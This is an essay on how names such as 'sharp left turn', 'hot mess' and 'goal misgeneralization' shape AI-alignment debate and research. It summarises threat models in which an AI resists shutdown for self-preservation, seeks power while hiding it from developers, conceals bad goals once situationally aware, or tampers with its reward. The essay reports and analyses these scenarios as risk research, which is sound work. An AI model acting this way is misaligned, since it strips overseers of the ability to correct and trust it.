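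A name can also be the title of a page that authors link to whenever they use the name. This saves more words, because readers who know the term can skip the link and others can choose whether to read the page's 400 words. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum also have tags, whose pages can hold a definition and a list of posts. Users add tags to posts by hand, so the list can include posts that never use the name.

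A name is easier to search for if it is distinctive, which is different from being vivid. "Foom" and "goal misgeneralization" work well because few other texts contain them. "Hot mess" is vivid but appears in many texts unrelated to AI, and "sharp left turn" also appears in driving directions. The plain names in the table at the start are among the easiest to search for.

Synonyms make an idea harder to find. Someone who searches for "foom" will miss a post that mentions only "hard takeoff" or "intelligence explosion", although many authors use these terms for nearly the same idea. Changing a name later causes the same problem, because nobody can update all the old posts, papers and comments by hundreds of people.

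Search tools that compare meanings make fixed names less necessary than they were in 2008. Hawkins and colleagues used one such technique to measure how similar two descriptions were. They turned each description into a list of numbers, called a vector, by averaging vectors for its main words, and then calculated the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The closer the cosine is to 1, the more similar the descriptions. A search engine can use the same measure to find a text that shares no exact words with the query. The experiment also gives a reason to keep long descriptions in the record, because different pairs' early descriptions of a figure were more alike than their final labels. A searcher who doesn't know a group's private label may be more likely to find the idea by using the words the group used before it had one.

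### The cost to newcomers

Each unfamiliar name adds to what a newcomer has to read. If each explanation takes 400 words, a newcomer has to read 2,000 words elsewhere to fully understand a post that uses five unexplained names. Newcomers are also the least likely to reach the thirteenth use, since some will leave before then. The regular members who choose the terms have already learned them and may no longer notice the effort that took.

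A defender of names can reply that an unfamiliar term at least shows newcomers that there is something to look up and gives them words to search for. A neutral description does neither, so a reader may understand a sentence about an AI that stops cooperating once it is strong without suspecting that people have been arguing about the idea for years.

This reply works best for names that look strange. Readers who met "foom" knew they didn't understand it, and several asked what it meant. "Sharp left turn" is three familiar words, so a newcomer could easily think it just means that an AI suddenly changed its behaviour. That reader would miss the claim about abilities and alignment, and would have no reason to search for it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that listeners who let a conversation continue signal that they believe they have understood, even when they have not. On a forum, the author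 doesn't get even that signal. Plain names such as "gradual disempowerment" carry some of the same risk, because a reader may guess the meaning and look no further, but the guess is likely to be closer.

Authors can avoid most of the drawback by giving the description and the name together at first use, with a link to more detail. Using the figures above, the first mention takes 38 words and each later one takes 3. A reader who sees the idea only once reads three words more than the description alone and learns what to search for.

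## How a name gives critics a common target: the case of the sharp left turn

Supporters of memorable names also claim that a name gives critics a common target. If everyone who doubts a scenario uses the same name for it, they can find each other's objections and argue about the same thing. "Sharp left turn" is a good test of this claim because the original post, a detailed breakdown by other researchers, several critiques and a long review of both sides are all public. Critics have also had a plain statement of the same idea from the start, so their choice between it and the name is evidence about the claim.

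### What Soares claimed

Soares titled his 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization, and the sharp left turn*. The title pairs the vivid name with a plain phrase, "capabilities generalization", that only names a topic. Soares states the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment in the text. Yudkowsky made the same claim in the same words that year in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI.

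Soares expects some team to build an AI that works well so far outside its training that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He predicts that the same leap will reveal that its alignment is shallow. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured apes with high inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on genes). The apes could not reason about fitness, so selection worked through drives such as hunger and sexual pleasure. Humans can reason about fitness, but they did not start eating and having sex for its sake, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without passing on their genes.

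Soares explains why abilities would carry over when goals do not by comparing good thinking to an "attractor well", a low point that things slide into from many directions. Many different training tasks push an AI towards good thinking because they all reward accurate beliefs and effective plans. The AI could use its plans for many different goals, and nothing pulls it as strongly towards the ones its developers intended. A capable planner also has reasons to get around restrictions. For example, survival helps with almost any goal, so the AI has a reason to resist shutdown even if it was trained to accept it.

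Soares illustrates the result with a fictional team called OpenMind. The team's AI follows instructions in video games, lets certain characters remove it from play, and answers moral questions correctly, so the team decides that alignment was easy. When the AI takes the sharp left turn, its training against wishful thinking still works in the new situation, but its training to accept shutdown fails. In a footnote, Soares distinguishes the sharp left turn from foom. An AI could take the turn by improving itself, but it need not, since humans left other animals far behind without being able to redesign their own minds.

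Soares also often hears the objection that a larger organization, such as a state, would already have a slightly weaker AI, which would stop any single system from taking control of the future. He answers that humans broke sharply with earlier trends, since with machines they far exceed other animals in speed, altitude and the cargo they can carry. The objectors usually reply that evolution did not optimize very intelligently, or that the human advantage came from inventing culture, which nothing within an existing culture can repeat. At that point Soares stops arguing and says that failing to believe in the hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it, which is true but could also be said of an imaginary problem.

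A commenter under the post made the more precise objection that an AI might become superhuman at science long before it pursues goals coherently, even if the two abilities share a logical structure. The commenter imagined someone before the industrial revolution who knew that matter and energy are equivalent and wrongly concluded that people who harnessed enormous amounts of energy would soon create enormous amounts of matter. Making even a human-sized pile of matter takes far more energy than people can generate. A reader has to know Soares's argument to see why the order in which abilities appear matters.

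### Splitting the scenario into claims

In an August 2022 post, Victoria Krakovna and three colleagues at the AI company DeepMind divided the sharp left turn into separate claims. In a November post, Krakovna and a slightly different group considered how people might get through a sharp left turn. Krakovna, who posts on the forums as Vika, collected both posts with related work in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022). The table lists the August claims with the team's arguments, which came mostly from *AGI Ruin*.

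| Claim | What it states | Argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI's capabilities generalize to many domains that its training did not target. | General intelligence has a core, a most effective way to update beliefs and choose actions. |
| 1a (optional) | Capabilities in different domains generalize at the same time. | Gains from intelligence are highly correlated. |
| 1b (optional) | The change happens in a sudden jump. | The team offers possible mechanisms. |
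| 2 | Alignment techniques that worked before fail during the change. | Alignment has no simple core, and accepting correction does not come naturally to a capable planner. |
| 3 | People cannot prevent the change or align the AI during it. | People cannot coordinate to avoid building such systems. |

The team describes two ways claim 3 could come true. People might not notice the change, because it is too fast or they aren't paying attention, or they might notice but fail to make progress on alignment in time.

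The team also looked for mechanisms that could make capabilities generalize far. Most of them involve an AI that learns or reasons outside its training process, much as human culture changes faster than human genes. The AI might write documents to itself or search for better prompts. Training might produce a general method of learning that replaces separate tricks for separate domains. The AI might gain a memory, even if developers try to limit it, because its outputs affect the world, which supplies its later inputs. In another version, an explanation of step-by-step reasoning lets the AI do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it previously needed for a day's worth.

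A sudden jump could come from what the team calls a capability overhang. Suppose an AI improves steadily at many skills but lacks another skill it needs to use them well. When it acquires that skill, all the others become more useful at once. The missing skill might be situational awareness, an understanding of its place in the world and of how people train and use it.

These statements gave critics something definite to disagree with. One commenter, responding to the team's written definition, questioned what counts as a new domain in claim 1. People who learned to crawl on hardwood floors can crawl on carpet, but people who learned to hunt fly larvae need more training to hunt big game. Whether humans show far generalization therefore depends on how different two tasks must be to count as separate domains.

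The November post examines a plan in which developers would find a model with beneficial goals before the turn and rely partly on the model itself to protect those goals during it. The model would do so because an AI generally has a reason to want its future self to pursue its current goals. Developers would teach the model about its situation only after they had detected good goals, because a model that becomes aware of its situation while it has bad goals may hide them.

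The team thought this more promising than trying to align a model in the middle of a turn, and advised anyone assessing an alignment proposal to ask which of the two it attempts. But the team had serious doubts about the plan. Models with good goals may be very hard to find, and people may not be able to tell what is happening inside a model. A model might also be unable to think about its own goals until it gains general planning ability, which would arrive with the turn.

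That last doubt depends on claim 1a, because if all capabilities generalize together, the model learns to reflect on its goals too late to protect them. The team thought reflection would probably come earlier, since many people who aren't good planners in general can still predict that a trip to Las Vegas might make them a gambler. Whether the team's November plan could work therefore depended partly on a sub-claim it had marked as optional in August, which nobody could tell from the name.

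Commenters also objected to the plan. One argued that the main danger is that an AI's existing goals could stop producing what people want once it has more options, rather than that it swaps them for new ones. Krakovna replied that she counted the first problem as part of preserving goals. Another commenter concluded that if the team's framing was right, the sharp left turn "does not seem all that decision-relevant", because people would have to do most of the work before it happened.

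### A broader model that needs fewer claims

When Krakovna later reviewed the August post, she still endorsed its list of claims. She said writing it had helped her understand the threat model "better (or at all)". She knew the name and had read the argument before writing the post, so this understanding came from breaking the scenario into separate claims.

Krakovna also came to see the sharp left turn as a special case of the threat model her group considered most likely, which DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022) sets out. The group asked how misaligned AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe if it did cause one, without addressing how likely that was. It expected developers to scale up existing kinds of models and train them further with human feedback. In this scenario, an AI that plans towards an unintended goal then seeks power and hides this from its developers,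 and important people fail to understand the warning signs.

According to Krakovna's review, this model includes far generalization and people's failure to intervene. It leaves out the claims that all capabilities generalize together and that they do so in a jump. It also leaves out the strong form of claim 2, that alignment techniques fail because they are fundamentally unsuited to the new system. A weaker form is probably enough, such as the claim that tools for inspecting an AI system's internal workings fail to detect deceptive reasoning.

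Adding claims to a scenario cannot make it more probable. Suppose, for illustration, that the broader model has a 20% chance of being right, and that if it is right, the strong form of claim 2 has a 50% chance of also being true. The probability that both are true is then 10%. If a sudden jump has a 50% chance given both, the probability of all three is 5%. Using the vivid name as a target is therefore risky, because "sharp" suggests the jump. A critic who shows that progress will be gradual may seem to have answered the whole worry, even though the broader model, with its 20% chance, does not need a jump.

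DeepMind also sorted other threat models by technical cause and by the path to catastrophe. One cause is specification gaming, where feedback during training rewards behaviour the developers do not want. The other is goal misgeneralization, which is close to the central idea of the sharp left turn but implies no particular speed. The two paths are a single system that seeks power and a complicated interaction among many systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop.

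Critics could target this scheme too, although its names are plain. In 2023, *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* called the scheme inadequate because it did not distinguish finely enough between the technical causes in some of the models.

The group's table mostly identifies threat models by surname, with a number for someone who has more than one, as in "Christiano2". A surname doesn't describe the threat model, but it was enough for specialists who wanted to compare arguments. The companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, lists each model's strengths and weaknesses. It says that Joseph Carlsmith's report, for example, splits its argument into six claims, gives each a probability and arrives at a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The reviewers found this breakdown helpful for locating disagreements, but worried that it might make the total too low, because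 people rarely give a claim a probability close to 100% even when they should.

### The opposite claim

Some critics argue that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Steven Byrnes (2025) reviewed both sides in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* and traced this claim mainly to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope. As he summarizes their argument, people usually find it easier to know what they want than to know how to get it. For example, Byrnes has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he firmly opposes making one. An AI that learned people's preferences could therefore apply them to plans that nobody yet knows how to carry out. If it was unsure, it could ask or act cautiously.

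Pope also rejects the evidence from evolution. Humans pass ideas to each other at a much higher rate than other animals do, and language models already resemble humans in this respect. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect AI to repeat the leap that separated humans from other animals.

Byrnes thinks this leaves out part of what drove the leap. Progress requires people to generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. Byrnes expects some future AI to do the same in every field without supervision. Its capabilities would still work in unfamiliar situations because it could test against reality whether its beliefs were true and its plans worked, but it would have no comparable test of whether its goals were good.

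Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of how people train AI. He replaces it with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans, gives them drives such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain, and tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to have high genetic fitness, and in the test they mostly behave as if they wanted it too. She leaves and returns in 2025 to find ice cream, video games and contraception. Two critics of the sharp left turn, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, would reply that Ev should be fairly content, since humans have not died out and still have children. Byrnes thinks there is no way to settle whether she should be content, because Ev is fictional and readers can give her whatever standard they like. He cares more that she is surprised, and that people who build AI might be surprised in a similar way.

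Byrnes thinks much of the disagreement is about how closely people will supervise the AI. If they check every step, they can update their instructions whenever the AI discovers something new, and the optimists' argument looks strong. If the AI makes one discovery after another by itself, good behaviour in earlier tests is much less reassuring. Byrnes expects the second kind of AI and is mostly pessimistic. In early 2025 he wrote that publicly available models could not yet make discoveries this way to any significant degree, though that may not be true of later models.

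One reader answered that developers give AI models a far more detailed picture of human wishes than Ev gave humans, because the models learn from millions of anecdotes, legal cases and works of philosophy. The reader also expected gradual progress, citing an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computing power for the initial phase of training rises with the 20th power of the desired accuracy. On that estimate, a 10% improvement takes about 6.7 times as much computing power (1.1²⁰). With gradual progress, developers would learn from each generation of models before building a much stronger one.

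Another commenter suggested that an AI drifts further from its original purpose the longer it goes between corrections. Byrnes accepted that continuous correction would prevent the kind of problem he had in mind if AI systems always had the same powers and ways of thinking as their supervisors, but he called that assumption dubious. The post *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn: Optimization Slack* returned to the idea in September 2025, and people were still linking to Byrnes's review in 2026.

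### One name with several meanings

The reader who expected gradual progress told Byrnes that "sharp left turn" brought to mind something getting out of control overnight. Byrnes replied that he meant the change from AI that cannot learn by itself in an open-ended way to AI that can, and that this could take longer than a night. He distinguished this change from larger training runs. Humans, for example, have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. After several long comments, the reader decided that the two did not disagree very much.

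In this exchange, the name gave both people a subject to discuss, but they understood it differently. Other writers have also used the name for different things.

| Who | What the "sharp left turn" is | Is it sudden? | Does it include failed alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2022 | AI starts to work very well far outside its training | He describes a leap | He predicts it as a result |
| Krakovna and colleagues, August 2022 | A set of claims about capabilities, alignment and human responses | Optional | Yes |
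| Krakovna and colleagues, November 2022 | A possible rapid increase in capabilities | Yes | No, the plan tries to prevent it |
| The Alignment Forum's entry *Sharp Left Turn* | Capabilities generalize in training and earlier alignment does not | Not stated | Yes |
| Byrnes, 2025 | AI begins open-ended learning by itself | Not necessarily | No, he treats it as a danger |

The differences between these meanings affect the argument, although the meanings overlap and a careful reader can usually tell which one a writer intends. If the term includes failed alignment, then by definition no AI can stay aligned through a sharp left turn. Soares talks about keeping a system aligned through one, so he must mean the change in capabilities.

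### Readers who missed the mechanism

A well-known name can also hide the fact that people have not absorbed the argument behind it. In an unsigned review of Soares's post, *Sharp Left Turn*, the reviewer complains that many people in the field had read the post but still missed its account of why alignment would break. They took the sharp left turn to mean only that capabilities generalize more than alignment. The reviewer had spent much of 2023 trying to explain the mechanism.

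On the reviewer's account, a neural network early in training may be a loose collection of methods that together roughly pursue some goals. Training strongly favours changes that improve performance. A more coherent planner may perform better but store its goals differently, so training pushes the network towards such a planner without pushing it to keep the old goals. Alternatively, one part of the collection may be slightly better at planning than the rest and gradually come to dominate the network, bringing its own goals with it.

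This is weaker evidence against the name than it first appears. The reviewer is complaining about people who had read or skimmed the post, and lists poor writing and the difficulty of the subject among the possible causes, but does not blame the phrase "sharp left turn". The reviewer also admits to not understanding the problem well. Still, people who think they know what a name means have little reason to reread the argument behind it, and they could keep using the name to discuss the scenario without noticing that they misunderstand it.

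A commenter under Soares's post could not see why a sharp left turn was likely and listed four possible explanations, including sudden jumps in capability and an AI that tampers with its own reward. The commenter asked whether the jumps were the main reason, and why Soares focused on future AI when researchers could already study problems such as reward tampering in existing systems. With the name, the commenter could ask a short question, but still had to reconstruct the argument before anyone could answer it.

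Plain wording did not prevent misunderstanding either. Another reader told a defender of the claim "capabilities generalize further than alignment" that it sounded like a statement about traits an AI already has, as if accurate beliefs would work in more environments than honesty would. The reader suspected that the defender meant a claim about which traits an AI acquires by default in training.

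### Whether anything could count against it

Soares expects critics to say that his scenario is unfalsifiable. He predicts that AI will score better and better on tests of alignment before the turn, so good results do little to change his mind. He replies that he is saying in advance which results he would not count as evidence against it, such as a language model that handles moral questions as well as it handles other questions. He concedes that his view has an "inconvenient property", because today's sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late.

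He names things that could change his mind. A technical understanding of intelligence might undermine his model, and AI that passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn might too. He doesn't specify those levels and only hopes to recognize them. A full superintelligence that had never taken the turn would convince him, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

Bayes' rule shows why the missing levels matter. It gives the odds of one view against another after some evidence:

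new odds = old odds × P(evidence | first view) / P(evidence | second view).

Suppose someone starts with even odds between a view that predicts a sharp left turn and a view that rules one out. On the first view, if each new generation of AI has a 10% chance of taking the turn, the chance of five generations without one is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. On the second view, it is 100%. After five generations without a turn, the odds on the first view fall from 1 to 0.59, which lowers its probability from 50% to 37%. But if the first view allows no turn until some unspecified level of capability, both views predict the same five generations without one, and the odds don't change.

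Soares's reply is therefore fair on moral questions but otherwise incomplete. He can reasonably discount a result that his model predicts, but critics also need a result that would contradict it, and he gives them one only for the very end. The vivid name doesn't affect this. An estimate of when the turn becomes likely would be more useful.

### Which words the critics used

Apart from Soares's original post and *AGI Ruin*, Byrnes lists nine posts on the subject. Three have "sharp left turn" in their titles, although one is a reply that repeats Pope's title. Two use a version of the plain phrase. The other four use neither and mostly discuss evolution and genetic fitness.

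The title of Cannell's post, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, is a joke that works only if readers know the name. Millidge's title, *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*, reverses the plain sentence "capabilities generalize further than alignment". A critic cannot reverse "sharp left turn" in this way because it is not a claim. Critics can use the name to identify the scenario they doubt, and the plain sentence to say what is wrong with it.

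The best comparison is *Will Capabilities Generalise More?*, which Ramana Kumar, a co-author of both DeepMind refinements, posted in June 2022. Vika's listing shows 39 comments on his post, four on the August refinement and nine on the November one. The vivid name in the refinements' titles evidently did not guarantee a discussion. But Kumar posted first, and his title asks a question, which invites answers, so we can't conclude from these numbers that plain wording attracts more critics.

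One long exchange under Kumar's post never used the name "sharp left turn". A commenter, John, argued that developers can use feedback to improve an AI's capabilities but cannot rely on it for alignment, because people often fail to notice when something has gone wrong, even in hindsight. Another commenter, TurnTrout, strongly disagreed. He argued that feedback shapes how an AI thinks, and that the AI does not have to make getting high feedback its goal. If developers penalize a model each time they catch it lying, it might learn to be honest, or it might learn something quite different. The two later talked in person, and TurnTrout agreed with a claim that he considered substantially different from the one he had read in John's comment.

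During the same discussion, someone asked John for a heading so his argument could be added to Kumar's list, and suggested "Capabilities can be optimised using feedback but alignment cannot". John offered a longer version, that people who design systems and fix problems get a robust feedback signal for capabilities but not for alignment. Both headings state the point in dispute, and a critic could attack either without knowing special vocabulary.

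The vivid name has been more useful for gathering the debate in one place. Byrnes sends readers who want more posts to the "Sharp Left Turn" tag, which includes arguments from people who disagree about what the phrase means.

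## Whether a name helps turn a worry into research

If a name helps research start, as Alexander and Sabien suggest, we would expect someone to go on to define the named failure precisely and test it. We can compare a vivid name from the past few years, "hot mess", with two plain ones, "goal misgeneralization" and "gradual disempowerment". "Deceptive alignment", a 2019 name for an AI pretending during training to share its developers' goals, also came before the experiments on it.

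### Hot mess

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) introduced the name in an essay questioning whether a superintelligent AI would be "supercoherent", meaning that it would pursue a single goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. Many arguments that AI could destroy humanity assume it would. He doubted this assumption because humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet and still have inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves. He hypothesized instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

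He tested the hypothesis in the same essay, with help from 14 scientists he knew. Four of them drew up lists of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people ranked the entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

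Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. An intelligent animal may also look incoherent only because people can't follow its plans. A less coherent agent can still be more effective. In his rough formula, effectiveness is total capability multiplied by the share the agent applies coherently, so an agent with ten times the capability and half the coherence would be five times as effective.

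The essay also outlined a better test. A footnote restated the hypothesis in terms of bias, meaning consistent deviation from what people want, and variance, meaning unpredictability. The essay suggested measuring a model's coherence by how well its performance holds up when researchers slightly change the task or repeat the training with different random choices.

Almost three years later, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured bias and variance in existing models. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors. Instead of retraining a model, they gave the same model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

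error = bias² + variance.

"Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model fails the same way every time and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

For coding tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed. Suppose there is only one test, the model passes it with probability p, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The error is then 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which here equals p. A model that passes one time in ten therefore has an error-incoherence of 10%, and one that passes nine times in ten has 90%, although the variance is 0.09 in both cases.

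The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to this property. It describes a hypothetical model with very little variance and even less bias, which would count as extremely incoherent although it almost never goes wrong. A rock would count as extremely coherent. Someone who knows only the name would probably expect a "hot mess" to fail often, but the measure describes how errors divide between bias and variance, not how many there are.

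Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. They had four main results:

- **Length.** Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Both groups scored about equally well, so the link between pass rate and incoherence in the example above probably does not explain the difference.
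- **Size.** Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, but this trend was noisy.
- **A toy task.** The researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance.
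- **Averaging.** Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. With 32 answers, about 3% of the original variance should remain.

These results only partly support the 2023 hypothesis, because larger models were not always less coherent. The researchers also chose tasks with clear correct answers. They worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a capable model on a badly specified goal.

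The essay clearly led to this research. In a post about the paper, Anthropic describes the project as taking the hypothesis from survey data to measurement. But the essay offered much more than a name. It stated the hypothesis in plain words and suggested how to measure it, and its author was able to help carry out the work. The experiments rely on the footnote about bias and variance, and no part of their design depends on the image of a mess. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, lists *The Hot Mess of AI* as a poster for 2026, so the image did not keep the paper from being accepted.

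### Goal misgeneralization

Here the experiments came before the name. Langosco and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. They first posted their paper in 2021 as "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning" and had renamed it *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by the time they published it in 2022.

The old wording had two drawbacks that probably explain the change. "Objective robustness" is the quality an AI lacks when it fails in this way, so writers had to add another word to refer to the failure. "Objective" can also mean "impartial". "Goal misgeneralization" names the failure itself and identifies the goal as the part of the system that generalizes badly.

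In the best-known experiment, the researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still get around the obstacles, but it behaved as if its goal were to reach the end of the level.

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) explains that the original paper defines the failure in terms of reward. An agent that earned a high reward in training earns a low one in a new environment, although it still acts capably. This can happen if the training was not varied enough, or if a proxy coincided with the intended goal in training but not in the new environment. In the game, the end of the level was a proxy for the coin.

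The original paper also gives a more formal definition that compares how well a system's behaviour fits an agent with a goal and how well it fits a device without one. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that this definition has limited practical use, because someone has to decide in advance how likely each possible goal is, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments.

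Other researchers then worked on the problem under its new name. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) added more examples from deep learning. The researchers designed many of them to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it would occur in practice. The paper suggests estimating this by varying features that stayed fixed in training and counting how many lead to the failure.

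*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a formal model to compare two training objectives. Developers usually try to maximize an AI's average reward. The alternative is to minimize its greatest regret, where regret is the best possible reward minus the reward the AI gets.

Suppose the coin is at the right-hand end in 99% of training levels and reaching it earns a reward of 1. An agent that always runs to the end averages 0.99, and an agent that always goes to the coin averages 1. If developers accept any agent within 0.02 of the best average, they may choose the one that ignores the coin. That agent's regret is 1 in every level where the coin is elsewhere, so a method that minimizes the greatest regret would reject it. The paper shows that the failure can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the greatest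 regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust to the failure than the standard method, although they did not always minimize the greatest regret.

Of the three names, this one has the clearest record of theory, experiments and proposed remedies. The name cannot have caused the first experiments, because the researchers had already described them in other words. It may have helped later researchers find each other's work, but any fixed term could have done the same.

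### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, introduced the name in January 2025. The paper describes its argument as a generalization of earlier work, including publications from 2018 and 2023, on how AI might affect individual key societal systems. Research on parts of the problem therefore began years before it was named.

At least one version of the scenario had also appeared without a name. In a footnote to his essay on the hot mess theory, Sohl-Dickstein listed other disasters that seemed to him at least as plausible as a misaligned superintelligence. In one, AI systems outcompete people at every economically viable task. People live on their savings until they can no longer afford food and shelter, and then they die.

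*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (August 2025) turned a similar scenario into a flowchart, in which AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, displaces people from paid work, and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. The paper classifies the risk as unintended and as the product of many agents. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. The flowchart draws on a scenario of gradual disempowerment, but the paper calls the risk "gradual loss of control".

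A year later, *Why do we need social singularity* examined two accounts of this kind, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both assume that AI will keep improving without interruption, which is worth questioning. In the flowchart, for example, people become too poor to buy food, and such a collapse might also leave companies without the customers and money they need to keep improving AI.

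The flowchart and the critique make the scenario more explicit, but neither is an experiment. Moving a coin in a video game is much easier than testing a claim about a whole society, and this difference probably affects the kind of research that follows much more than the choice of name does.

| Name | When named | When defined precisely | When tested or modelled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot mess | March 2023 | Outlined in 2023, full measure in January 2026 | Survey in 2023, AI models in 2026 | Errors are less consistent after longer reasoning, with mixed results for model size |
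| Goal misgeneralization | By 2022, after an earlier name | 2021 | 2021 | Agents can keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal |
| Gradual disempowerment | January 2025 | January 2025, in words only | Flowchart in August 2025 | An explicit chain of steps, with no experimental result |

### Why three successes prove little

In the three cases, research followed both vivid and plain names, but this does not show that the names caused any of it, because an important idea is likely to attract both a name and research.

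A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose researchers propose 40 important worries and 160 minor ones. They name 30 of the important worries and 40 of the minor ones. Half of the important worries and 5% of the minor ones lead to research, whether or not they have a name.

| | Important | Minor | Number that lead to research | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 30 | 40 | 15 + 2 = 17 of 70 | 24% |
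| Unnamed | 10 | 120 | 5 + 6 = 11 of 130 | 8% |

The named worries lead to research almost three times as often, although the names have no effect at all.

The author matters too, because well-known researchers have more readers, which makes the names they coin more likely to last, and more colleagues and money for follow-up work. Sohl-Dickstein's essay is a small example. He later helped study the hot mess theory, which he had named, in a paper that did not study the economic disaster in his essay's footnote. But he had already given the theory a whole essay and a survey, so his interest in it could explain both the name and the research.

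The comparison also leaves out forgotten names, because people look for examples among the names they know, and those are mostly names that caught on. If researchers coined fifty other names that nobody took up, three successes would be a poor record, but nobody has a list of the failures.

### Jargon and citations

A study can avoid the problem of forgotten names by counting every paper in a field, including those nobody cites. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, did this for 21,486 articles on cave research. They found a statistically significant relationship between a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract and fewer citations. They advise scientists to use jargon only where they cannot avoid it.

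Noichl (2021), in *Jargon for Trouble*, found a similar pattern in 64,813 philosophy articles. Martínez and Mammola had identified jargon using glossaries of cave science, but Noichl used how rare words are in everyday English. After adjusting for the age of the articles, he estimated that those with simpler titles gained about 0.92 extra citations over ten years, about a seventh of the 6.45 citations that the average article from 2010 had.

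Noichl offers two explanations. Difficult titles may put readers off, or they may be more common on specialized articles, which interest fewer people. He did not think the data could show which was right. Simple writing is not always cited more, either. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* tested common advice about abstracts and found that half of the suggestions, including the usual ones about brevity and clarity, were associated with significantly fewer citations.

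These studies are evidence against opaque names more than vivid ones. "Foom" would count as jargon on Noichl's measure because the word is so rare, and "misgeneralization" probably would too. "Hot mess" would look like plain English because both words are common. A commenter on Noichl's post called this a flaw in the measure, because philosophers often give familiar words such as "free" and "valid" special meanings, and readers then wrongly think they understand them. The name "sharp left turn" caused the same kind of misunderstanding. A measure of how rare words are can't detect this problem. Citations, in turn, don't show that anyone started new research. Research on funny or catchy titles is more relevant, but it gives little evidence that humour brings more citations.

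### A test with matched ideas

An easy test could start from an old list of threat models, such as DeepMind's 2022 table, which labels most entries by surname. Researchers could note which entries also had a coined name at the time and count the later experiments on each one. A fixed list would include ideas that people have since forgotten, and comparing entries by the same author would reduce the effect of reputation. It would not remove the effect of importance, because authors may save their best names for the ideas they value most.

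Only random assignment would deal with that. Researchers could collect descriptions of hypothesized failures that nobody has named and prepare three versions of each: one with a vivid name, one with a plain name of the same length, and one with only a neutral description. The rest of the text would stay the same, and no version would show the author. The researchers would publish one version of each idea, chosen at random, and count how many ideas in each group led to an experiment within, say, three years.

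Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 10% of the ideas with neutral descriptions lead to an experiment and 20% of those with plain names do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

ideas in each group, or nearly 600 in all. The field is unlikely to have that many new ideas to spare.

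A smaller trial could measure an earlier step, the choice of what to research. Each participant would read six unfamiliar ideas, two with neutral descriptions, two with plain names and two with vivid names, and a month later would choose one for a short research project. If the wording made no difference, participants would choose each kind about a third of the time. If they chose plain names more often than neutral descriptions, having a name helped, and if they chose vivid names more often than plain ones, the image helped too. The researchers should also ask participants to explain the idea they chose, because a vivid name could attract people to a scenario they have misunderstood and send the research in the wrong direction.

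## Whether vivid names carry warnings to people with little time

Most ministers, legislators and journalists will never read a threat model. Supporters of memorable names hope that a phrase such as "treacherous turn" will warn them anyway. The warning works only if a busy person notices it, understands it and acts on it, and a name that helps with one of these steps can hinder another.

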